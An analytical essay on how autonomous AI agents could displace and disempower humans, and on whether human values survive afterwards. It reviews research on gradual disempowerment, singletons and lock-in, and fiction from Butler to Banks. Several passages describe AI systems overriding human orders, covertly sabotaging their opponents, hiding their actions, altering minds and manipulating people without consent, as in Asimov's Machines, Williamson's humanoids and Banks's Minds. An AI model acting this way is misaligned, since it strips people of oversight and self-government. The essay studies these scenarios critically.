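# Human displacement by autonomous economic agents and the fate of human values afterwards

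## What displacement means and what could happen to human values

Human displacement by autonomous economic agents means that people lose their roles in production, management, ownership or government to machines. An autonomous economic agent is a machine system that earns, spends, contracts or manages without a person deciding each step. Novelists described such futures long before anyone could build the machines, and philosophers, economists and forecasters have since added their own versions. In some accounts people end up rich and idle, while in others they go hungry as the economy booms, or die out. It helps to compare the accounts by how people lose their roles, who makes decisions afterwards, and what happens to human values. Human values are whatever people care about, including goals, attachments and moral judgements, and people do not agree on a single list of them.

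### The roles people could lose

People influence a society partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because nothing works without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call these the explicit and implicit ways of keeping an economy or a state in line with what people want. They suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

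Workers have both kinds. They can strike or refuse to work for an industry they dislike, and they have received about 60% of US output as wages for over a century. A harmful industry that can use competent machines no longer needs the workers who refuse. Consumers steer production by what they buy, and household spending makes up around 70% of US output. But most households get their money from work, so their influence as consumers depends on their influence as workers unless they have another source of income.

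Managers can weigh things other than profit when they choose staff, suppliers and investments. Competition threatens this role because a firm that has people check every decision may lose to one that lets software decide.

Ownership looks more secure, since owners receive income without having to be useful. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect that full automation would probably leave control with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. But even secure property can become less important. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, describes a "dual" economy in which machines respect human property and both sides accumulate capital. The human part continues, relatively stagnant, while its share of the whole economy falls towards zero.

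Researchers disagree about whether people would keep their role as voters after losing their economic roles. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for corporations run by AI, argues that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate, and could tax and redistribute what such corporations earn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects people to lose political influence as they lose economic leverage. The central question is whether a vote still counts when the state doesn't need the voter for anything else. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue more than on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence leans towards the pessimistic view but doesn't settle the question, because even those states need people to staff their ministries and armies.

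Officials and soldiers can check a leader by refusing to act. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Officials can also stall, and the difficulty of moving a large bureaucracy limits what a leader can impose. A government that automated its offices and army would escape these limits and have less to fear from an uprising.

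### Disempowerment without poverty or extinction

People can be displaced without being disempowered, which means losing effective influence over what happens. For example, a shopkeeper who hands the books to an accountant still runs the business.

People can also be disempowered without going hungry or dying. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes three conditions that tend to be lumped together as disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who drills a willing team has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile pursuits. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the shape of civilisation by humanity as a whole. Disenfranchised people could still eat well,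 raise families and feel free from day to day.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction in economic terms. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth through capital, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of economic influence falls. As an invented example, if human and machine incomes start out equal and then grow by 2% and 20% a year respectively, after thirty years people are about 80% richer but receive less than 1% of all income. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy's measured output is high.

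A loss of influence might also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of failure modes, classes human disempowerment as permanent when humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. The paper lists this outcome separately from extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse, and says it could happen to large, healthy and prosperous populations.

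Delegation alone does not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because people who have handed decisions to machines may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements available, and run institutions able to revise the arrangement. On the gradual route they sketch, transferring authority first erodes human agency, and then the means of recovery disappear. They ask for separate evidence of each step. Evidence that people have very little influence today, or have had little for a century, does not show that they can never get it back.

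Whether people have lost control also depends on which people are meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is relative, so one group can have it where another has lost it. People can also lose it without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts the systems they depend on. In a world owned by a few heirs, nearly everyone alive could be powerless. Bales would still not call humanity disenfranchised there, because even the whims of a single human dictator count as human influence over civilisation on Bales's account.

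Researchers sometimes use "disempowerment" for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for it in single chat transcripts, where an AI assistant may nudge a user into a view or an action at odds with the user's own values. This is different from losing influence over an economy or a state, though many such nudges might add up to that.

### Four fates of human values

Human values change even without machines. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson tells Katja Grace that people's values about gender, family, work and religion have already changed a great deal. So the survival of human values has to allow for some change. It means roughly that what steers the future is still something people today would recognise and mostly endorse, though there is no sharp line between this and drift.

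Human values can persist even if human labour does not. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their sleeping children. The guard supplies the labour, and the parents' care for their children directs it. If an AI replaces the guard, the parents' values still direct the work. The speaker thinks human workers have no chance of competing with advanced AI in the long run, but treats the survival of human values as a separate question.

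Value drift is a gradual change, which nobody chooses, in the values that guide a society or a line of agents. Norms changed this way as societies slowly moved from farming to industry. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that digital minds have to worry about drift too. Later generations of machines may therefore not be loyal even if the first one is.

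Replacement is a more complete change, in which goals that people never held take over. The July 2025 talk describes hypothetical "locust-like" value systems, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Agents with these values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

The remaining possibility is lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, will very probably last for a very long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* imagines that engineers had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s. Those systems would have absorbed the moral defects of the period, and many people at the time would have seen no problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime that wanted its values to last could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human supporters, who waver. Forethought's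 *AGI and Lock-in* examines at length whether such an arrangement could technically last for millions of years.

Values could also get stuck without any regime intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person holds values V, and the assistant keeps a model M of them. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, and experience moves V a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that would work best under current conditions. The full model also includes the influence of neighbours and random drift.

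If we leave those two out and conditions shift at a steady speed v, the rules imply that the gap between E and V settles at (v/w)(1 + α/λ). If the assistant has no influence, α is zero and the gap is v/w. If α is ten times λ, so that the assistant is persuasive and slow to update, the gap is eleven times as wide. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

This is weaker than true lock-in, because values in the simplified version still change, but late. The model also scores values by how well they fit prevailing conditions. Tomašev and colleagues avoid making any ethical claim about that fit, but in an economy run by machines, people should perhaps resist values that fit the conditions well.

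### When people and their values part company

People can survive while their values lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative form of disempowerment in which human culture might flourish as never before but have little effect on what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who live in states that others run. Influence on people's minds could go further and leave a comfortable population that no longer wants what its grandparents wanted.

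People might also lose their influence while something like their values carries on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI must be bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that machines aligned with human interests, meaning they pursue what people want, might handle hard problems better. The argument depends heavily on that alignment. If it fails later, people who have given up their influence may have no way to correct it. In the most extreme futures, no biological humans remain, but descendants or other successors keep some of what people cared about. Whether that counts as survival or loss is a moral question, and writers on the subject disagree about it.

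### One power or many, and how fast

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than the best people in nearly every field) would qualify. A singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents, as a liberal state does. In a multipolar world, by contrast, many agents or states compete and none can overrule the rest.

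A singleton could stop arms races, ruinous rushes to colonise space and evolutionary trends that nobody wants. But if it turns bad, no neighbour remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and Bostrom thinks good enough surveillance might make it permanently stable. This makes a singleton the natural setting for locking in values, whether good or terrible. In 2005, Bostrom judged that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form one eventually.

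The effect of competition among many AIs on values is harder to predict. On the pessimistic view, machines copy themselves until resources run short, and any value that takes resources to honour disappears. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, doubts this because human values came out of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Affection helps hold such groups together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to explore.

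Beren's argument requires agents to have roughly equal power, gains from trade, and a memory of one another's past conduct. They must also be unable to calculate everything, so that rules such as "do not steal" save them effort. AIs might break several of these conditions, for instance by merging with one another or by working out the best moment to betray. Even if all the conditions held among machines, humans who had lost their economic weight would not have roughly equal power, so they would be excluded from the machines' cooperation, however kind the machines became to each other.

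The July 2025 talk adds that some competition, such as an arms race, leaves every party worse off than an available alternative, so the parties have a reason to agree on limits. Locusts have no such reason because they want the waste. Good values might lose to them even if everyone else coordinated perfectly.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual mechanism for a fast takeoff is recursive improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Bales notes that diminishing returns could slow this process. The speed of takeoff affects how people lose their roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts the sudden loss of control typical of fast-takeoff accounts with a gradual loss of human influence over one social system after another.

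A fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely, since whoever leads may get far enough ahead to stop the others from catching up. A slow takeoff tends to leave many competitors. But rival states could still form a singleton by treaty after a long, slow takeoff, and Bostrom allows that one might even arise because all advanced cultures come to share the same values.

### Stories, scenarios and forecasts

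Writers describe these futures for different purposes. A novelist has to make a story coherent but need not believe that anything like it will happen. A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, meant as an aid to reasoning and not necessarily as a prediction. A forecaster commits to a probability, a date, or both. For example, a novel could follow a family living under companies owned by machines, and a scenario could trace how machines came to own most companies. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that this happens by 2060.

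Readers easily mistake one kind of claim for another, especially when a scenario includes dates. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating possible catastrophes as established forecasts, and they distinguish an outcome from its probability. A low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Hopeful scenarios need the same care. An author who describes contented people under kind machines has shown that such a future can be imagined in detail. How much more the description can support depends on the argument behind it.

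## Five early stories of machines taking over work and government

Five stories published between 1863 and 1955 describe machines that take over human work, and in most of them the machines also take over government. People build the machines because they are useful, and the machines are rarely hostile at first. They stay useful for so long that nobody stops them in time. The stories differ in what people lose. In two of them, the machines are given almost the same instructions, but the stories leave opposite impressions.

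### Machines that improve because people use them

Samuel Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In June 1863, he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the pseudonym Cellarius. He proposed that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines, as natural selection drives the evolution of plants and animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Machines need no ambition to evolve this way, because people select them.

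Butler expected people to become domestic animals for the machines, much as horses and dogs are for people. He thought the machines would be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He also saw that this protection might not last. Machines already helped to make other machines, and people had an interest in extending that ability, so they were working to end the machines' dependence on humans.

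Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that anyone who thinks this impossible has admitted that human servitude has begun. But people can be unable to give something up without being governed by it, as with wheat. Butler would need to show that people can no longer choose which machines to build. His evidence, that more and more workers spend their lives tending machinery, shows only that choosing otherwise has become harder.

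Butler later recalled that this 1863 letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an invented country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines. In the machine chapters, the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them. Its writer fears how fast machines are developing, not any existing machine. Conscious beings have had perhaps twenty million years to develop, while machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand. He wants to destroy the most advanced machines while people still can, although he admits that they are harmless. He also doubts that human moral influence could control them, because he would never trust a machine's moral sense. In the letter, Butler had instead imagined machines free of envy and greed, with more self-control than people.

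In both versions the machines do their jobs well, and people lose their supremacy as a by-product. The people in the letter stay comfortable but lose their independence, while the Erewhonians give up the technology to remain independent.

### Artificial workers and the end of births

Butler's machines still need people to look after them. Karel Čapek removed that need in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in English in 1923. Its Robots are artificial workers that a factory makes from a substance resembling living matter. Their designer left out everything that does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano.

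The managers explain that a Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent per hour, including food. Busman, the business manager, predicts that factories will fail unless they buy Robots. Domin, the general manager, accepts that all workers will lose their jobs. He expects goods to become almost free, so people can live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that there was some virtue in toil.

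Ten years later, workers in America have revolted and smashed Robots, other people have armed the Robots against the workers, and governments have turned Robots into soldiers. Births have stopped. Dr Gall, the head of research, does not know why, but says that people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on Robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers order Robots "like mad". Gall thinks people would stone anyone who demanded a halt. Busman says that demand, not the management, controls output.

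This is the most convincing part of the play as an account of displacement. Each buyer gains from the next Robot, and the people who foresee the result have no say over the orders. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes Čapek's complaint to critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The end of births is less convincing. Idle people might well have fewer children, but the play gives no good reason why they would have none.

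The Robots eventually kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Gall had secretly made a few hundred Robots more like people, because Domin's wife Helena hoped such Robots would not hate humans. Busman answers that he changed only one Robot in a million, and that the Robots' numbers made human defeat certain sooner or later. Whichever explanation is right, humanity was already dying out before the general revolt.

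The Robots stop serving people but keep working. They issue a manifesto with orders to kill all people, save the factories and return to work. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and run out of room for products that nobody needs. They also face extinction, because they cannot have children and Helena has burned the formula for making more of them.

The Robots have inherited some of humanity's worst values. Their leader, Radius, tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and advises him to read history. But two of the more human Robots, Primus and a second Helena, love each other, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist sends them away as a new Adam and Eve. Love therefore outlives the human race, though Čapek never explains how the couple, who are sterile, could have children.

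### Factories that will not stop

Čapek's Robots go on producing after their customers are dead, while the factories in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", from the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy*, go on producing for living customers who want them to stop. The World Dick Made's *Autofac* summarises the plot. After a war, automatic factories keep supplying scattered American settlements with consumer goods while they expand and use up the country's natural resources. The settlers want to run their own industry again, but the factories have no way to receive that request. They do accept complaints, so the settlers report that their milk is "pizzled", a made-up word. The factory sends a machine to investigate, but the settlers cannot make it understand that they want the whole system shut down.

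They then set neighbouring factories against each other over scarce raw materials. The Kansas City factory seems destroyed, but deep underground it has begun building miniature replicas of itself, which it shoots out as metal seeds. The seeds let the factory reproduce without people, which Butler's machines could not do. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that Dick may have drawn on John von Neumann's 1948 theory of self-reproducing automata.

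The factories' success at supplying goods is a problem because nobody gave them a workable way to detect that the task was over. The settlers' values survive unchanged. They still want to provide for themselves, but they have lost control of the materials they would need. Their plan backfires, and the competition that should have destroyed the factories ends with factories that can spread anywhere. Later works on economies without consumers, including the essay "The Autofac Era", borrowed from the story.

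### Robots that forbid all risk

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) never leave people alone, unlike Dick's factories, which largely ignore them. The hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household robots in a small town. He finds that a rival has opened an agency for "humanoids", sleek black machines controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

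Underhill's business collapses in about a day, largely through ordinary commerce. The humanoids offer every home a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses Underhill further credit. A humanoid asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service, and tells him he has no real choice. When he drives through a red light, another explains that humanoids will soon do all the driving, because it is too dangerous for people, and that no town will need police once humanoids supervise everyone completely.

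A rule against danger has no obvious limit, since cooking, sport and scientific experiments all carry some risk. Kirkus Reviews describes life in *The Humanoids*, the novel that followed, as one where anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. The humanoids also treat unhappiness as harm. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, which compares Williamson's robots with Asimov's, notes that they operate on the brains of frustrated people to remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. At the end of the original story, they do this to their own inventor, who has tried to destroy them. Underhill, afraid of the same operation, assures them that he is happy, and sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

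The humanoids guard people from harm, as their instructions require, and Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) notes that they are extremely helpful. But they obey an order only when it fits their idea of safety. People stay alive and comfortable but lose risk, effort and achievement, and those who object can lose the capacity to do so. azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes Williamson's concern, after the atomic bombings of Japan, that well-meant technology "might have disastrous consequences in the long run".

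### Machines that sideline their opponents

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). It is set in 2052, when four Machines run the economies of the Earth's four regions, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. To build them, engineers designed a brain and used it to calculate a more complicated one. After ten such steps, no human could check the result. Ownership has lost its importance, because owners can use their factories only as the Machines direct. People follow the directions because they think it wise. One regional leader admits that his job is largely a sinecure, though another insists that his region could manage without its Machine.

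Small errors then appear. Steelworks produce too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Waste in the East approaches a tenth of one percent of output, about a hundred times its earlier level. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. As COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* explains, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines have widened their duty to protect people into a duty to protect humanity. The Machines cause the errors themselves so that their opponents lose positions from which they could damage the Machines and thereby harm everyone.

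The penalties are mild. The canal's chief engineer, who attended the Society's conferences, resigns after a cave-in that he blames on his Machine's figures. The head of an iodine plant loses his business to a more efficient rival and goes to work there for less pay.

The Machines succeed, and most of ordinary life survives. People still work, build cities and follow fashions in food. They have lost collective self-government, and hardly anyone knows it. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. Her reply overlooks that people could study those forces and try to resist them, and that the forces, unlike the Machines, did not single out resisters to lose their jobs.

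### Why one story is horrifying and the other almost reassuring

The wording of the rules does not explain the difference. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Robots must obey people unless an order conflicts with the First Law. Williamson's directive mentions obedience first, but his humanoids also put protection above it. Troynovant finds the same basic rules behind both outcomes. A strict reading of Asimov's clause about inaction would justify taking away Underhill's car.

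The humanoids must guard each person separately, so they have to deal with every kitchen knife as a danger, while the Machines guard humanity as a whole, which can survive a cave-in or a bankruptcy. This broader duty leaves individuals more freedom, but it also allows the Machines to sacrifice them. Asimov keeps the sacrifices small, though the rule doesn't require that. It would also permit a famine in one region if a Machine calculated that the famine would benefit humanity over the next century.

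The Machines and the humanoids also respond differently to hurt feelings. In the preceding story in *I, Robot*, Calvin describes an ideal robot ruler who would leave office after a decent term because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had governed them. The Machines show similar tact by hiding what they do to spare people's pride. When Byerley's staff ask one about the steel error, it says only that "the matter admits of no explanation". They don't alter people's minds, whereas the humanoids hide very little and treat unhappiness as a defect to cure by surgery.

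Point of view adds to the contrast. Williamson tells the story through a man who is losing his livelihood. In Asimov's story, Calvin, who likes robots "considerably better" than human beings, gives the reassurance to a politician she believes is a robot. Asimov Reviews describes even him as vaguely disturbed by her answer. Readers hear about the canal engineer's anger only from an official who finds it funny.

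In Bales's terms, Underhill's neighbours are both incapacitated and disenfranchised, because they can no longer pursue anything worthwhile and have no influence over the future. Asimov's characters are disenfranchised but can still live well. Neither group can reverse its situation. In both stories the machines conclude that people would suffer without them, so their duty to protect people gives them a reason to defeat anyone who tries to switch them off. Asimov's ending is happy only if the Machines are right about what is good for humanity, and nobody in the story can check. Iain M. Banks later imagined a society that knows machines govern it and is mostly glad that they do.

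## Iain M. Banks's Culture: machines govern and people live well

The Culture is a fictional civilisation of about thirty trillion people, governed largely by machines far more intelligent than they are. The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks introduced it in the novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and explained how it works in the essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025) calls it by far the most common answer people give when asked what a good future after AI would look like. Everyone in the Culture knows that the machines are in charge, whereas Asimov's Machines hide how much they control.

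### How the Culture works

Most people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. The most intelligent machines, called Minds, run the starships and most of the Orbitals, including their factories and transport. Simpler computers do the dull work. Banks places these below the level of consciousness, so a factory's computer is no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. People work only as a hobby. They don't use money and have little reason to steal.

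The Culture's people have no laws either. Neighbours stop inviting a rude person to parties. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a "slap-drone", a robot that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing.

Anyone may call a referendum on any issue, and every human or machine affected by the issue has one vote. A machine usually carries out the decision, while people take turns as liaison officers. Votes count for less on starships, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ship will pretend to listen when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

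In Banks's account, the Culture began about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and space habitats broke away from nation states and companies, which found self-sufficient settlements hard to control. People and AIs then worked together to survive. So the founders, unlike the workers in *R.U.R.*, had escaped their old rulers and employers before machines made human work unnecessary. Banks admits that the rebellion could easily have failed, but argues that repressive powers must win every time while rebels need to win only once. That may not hold if the rulers' soldiers and police are loyal machines, because the rulers might then also need to win only once.

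### Why the Minds are kind

The Minds don't need people. Banks describes the humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He gives two main reasons the Minds look after people anyway.

One is that AIs design new AIs to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thinking. Banks suggests that designers might also make them more willing to cooperate with people. The few that turn out antisocial can choose redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile.

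The other is curiosity. A machine could fill the universe with copies of itself, but then it would have nothing left to discover. Banks thinks any self-respecting AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. This is a fair reason why a mind with wide interests would not adopt locust-like values, but it doesn't show that such a mind would defeat one that had them. Banks assumes that runaway replicators, which occasionally appear in his galaxy, lose to "beings possessed of a more rounded wit".

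The desires that Banks lists do not include concern for people. Curiosity might stop a Mind from using humans as raw material, but scientists are curious about mice and still experiment on them. Banks also does not explain who made the first AIs kind, or how their kindness lasted through thousands of years in which AIs designed their own successors. Hanson's worry about value drift among digital minds applies directly here. Banks told Roberts (2014), in an interview conducted in 2010, that he was not very interested in debates about AI, and that arguing about its character was "jumping the gun". Because Banks assumes kind machines, as a novelist may, readers can learn something from the Culture about life under such machines but very little about how likely they are.

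### Which human values survive

People in the Culture live for 350 to 400 years and spend most of that time with the body of someone in their mid-twenties. They can switch off pain, release drugs from their own glands without becoming addicted, and change sex over about a year by wanting to. They also fall in love, raise children among aunts and cousins, climb mountains and make art. Some refuse the usual genetic changes, and others choose to live forever.

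In Banks's account, some of these freedoms also signal when society needs to change. If one sex has a better life, more people will change to it, until the imbalance creates pressure for equality. If most people spend their time drugged, something is wrong with reality and society should improve it. These signals resemble what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit ways of keeping a society aligned with human interests. But a strike costs an employer money, whereas a Mind loses nothing by ignoring unhappy people, so the signals depend on the Minds caring about people.

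People can also leave the Culture. When it went to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral, and many of its members never fully rejoined. An individual who leaves loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, watches where such people settle so that none of them can rule a less advanced planet as a god.

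Banks told Roberts that the Culture is about "what we call human values", though he preferred to call them sentient values. He named intelligence, empathy, altruism, pleasure and the relief of suffering. His list omits piety, honour and loyalty to one's nation, which are also human values but have little place in the Culture. Banks suspected that our species would have to alter its genes for xenophobia, if such genes exist, before it could live like this. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. A liberal reader will probably conclude that human values have survived there, but a devout reader may well disagree.

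### Citizens without power

Banks put the case against the Culture into his first novel about it. Horza, the shape-shifting hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans because he thinks they are on the side of life. He tells a Culture agent that machines rule her people and calls them "an evolutionary dead end". His choice of allies hurts his case, since the Idirans conquer other species in order to bring them under their God. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, suggests that Horza mainly dislikes the Culture for its lack of seriousness. Its warships have names such as *What Are the Civilian Applications?*

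Horza is right that machines rule the Culture. In Bales's terms, its people are not incapacitated, because they have every means to live well. Whether they are disenfranchised depends on how much power their votes give them. They did vote on the war, which most people in history could not do. But Minds carry out the decisions, and no human is clever enough to check them. In the novel *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds plots to trap a brutal species called the Affront. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

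A defender could answer that hardly anyone today has much influence over civilisation either, and that most people live far worse. Susan Calvin gives a similar reply in Asimov's story. But unlike the Minds, governments today still need their people. If the Minds turned cruel, people would have no realistic way to regain control, which is Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent disempowerment.

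### Covert intervention abroad

Contact tries to steer less advanced civilisations in directions the Culture approves of, and its secret service, Special Circumstances, carries out the morally dubious parts of this work. Banks told Roberts that the Culture had to be able to prove with statistics that its interference generally did good.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's machines manipulate a champion game player, Gurgeh, into entering a contest in the Empire of Azad, where a game decides who holds power. He beats the emperor and the empire collapses. Azad is cruel and few readers mourn it, but neither its people nor Gurgeh agreed to the machines' plan.

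In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture meddles in the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians and sets off a civil war. Roberts asked Banks whether this undermined the statistical approach. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the Culture admits the mistake and corrects its statistics. That is a reasonable way to learn from errors, but the Chelgrians suffered the war without having agreed to the risk.

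The Minds also have their own interest in these interventions. Heath points out that Contact works against "carbon fascists", people who think only human experience has value in itself. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Beychae suspects that the Culture wants machines to run every civilisation, and says that "Fewer people want that." Heath concludes that Contact is how the Culture copies itself, and that the Culture has no other purpose. It is plausible that the Culture copies itself through Contact, although Banks's essay says that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature Cultures. But the claim that the Culture has no other purpose goes too far, because most citizens rarely meet a Contact ship and seem to live for their friends and pleasures.

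### Purpose when nobody needs help

Banks thought that people hate to feel either exploited or useless. His solution was Contact, whose good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". He conceded to Roberts that at its worst this resembles the lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers. The feeling of usefulness is also second-hand for nearly everyone, because so few citizens do the work.

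Art doesn't fully solve the problem. Banks expected artists in the Culture to work for their own enjoyment, knowing that almost any Mind could do better. In *Look to Windward*, the exiled Chelgrian composer Ziller mocks people who have removed nearly all danger from their lives and then create false versions of it for excitement.

Heath argues that hobbies cannot give meaning to a life because they are optional, and a person could stop without it making any difference. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He notes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He enjoys swimming and video games although others are better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

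Amodei's point addresses being outperformed, which is easier to bear than being unnecessary. A mediocre nurse still has patients who need her. But Heath's argument fails for relationships, which are also optional. If someone stops visiting an old friend, the friend will notice, even if a Mind would be better company. The loss falls mainly on people who find meaning in curing a disease or feeding a family, because machines would do these things anyway.

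Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the problem further. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) summarises the book's imagined future as a society of abundance in which people mostly play and look for the meaning of life. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over people's paid jobs, from deep redundancy, in which their efforts outside work also lose their point. For example, a pill could replace exercise, and a robot might be a better parent.

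One of Bostrom's responses is that people can adopt goals that require their own effort. A machine can't reach the summit on behalf of a climber whose goal is to get there unaided. The philosopher Bernard Suits similarly held in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which Heath compares to the Culture, that games would be the essence of utopia. Such goals can absorb a person for years, but they don't entirely remove Heath's worry, since the climber could drop the goal tomorrow. A goal shared with other people is harder to drop. A choir member, for example, has promised to turn up, and the other singers want that person there, not a recording.

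### What AI company leaders take from the Culture

Several leaders of the AI industry admire the Culture books. Carroll recalls in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* that Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018. Language Log's *The future of AI* transcribes an interview in which Musk says the books are probably "the best envisioning of a future AI". Boucher and McAvan report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has praised the series as the best picture of a future after AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called Banks a huge personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his book club.

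Amodei takes Gurgeh's victory in that novel as a sign that the Culture's values win even in a game that a ruthless society designed, because fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy draw people together. Banks decided who won, so the example can illustrate this claim but can't support it. Amodei also leaves out that machines manoeuvred Gurgeh into playing, which fits poorly with counting autonomy among the winning values.

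Musk draws on the Culture for his economic ideas. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that money doesn't exist in the books. SpaceX's stock market debut made Musk the first trillionaire in June 2026. That month, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* that Musk expects robots to run out of things to do for people. Musk also proposes a "universal high income". The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune she worries that those who gain from AI will refuse to pay for everyone else.

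Boucher and McAvan argue that the industry's leaders have dropped Banks's politics and irony. They say the promise of future abundance helps to excuse lost jobs and undemocratic power today. They also partly blame the novels for making government by superintelligent machines look normal. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, denies in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* that Musk or Bezos has misread Banks.

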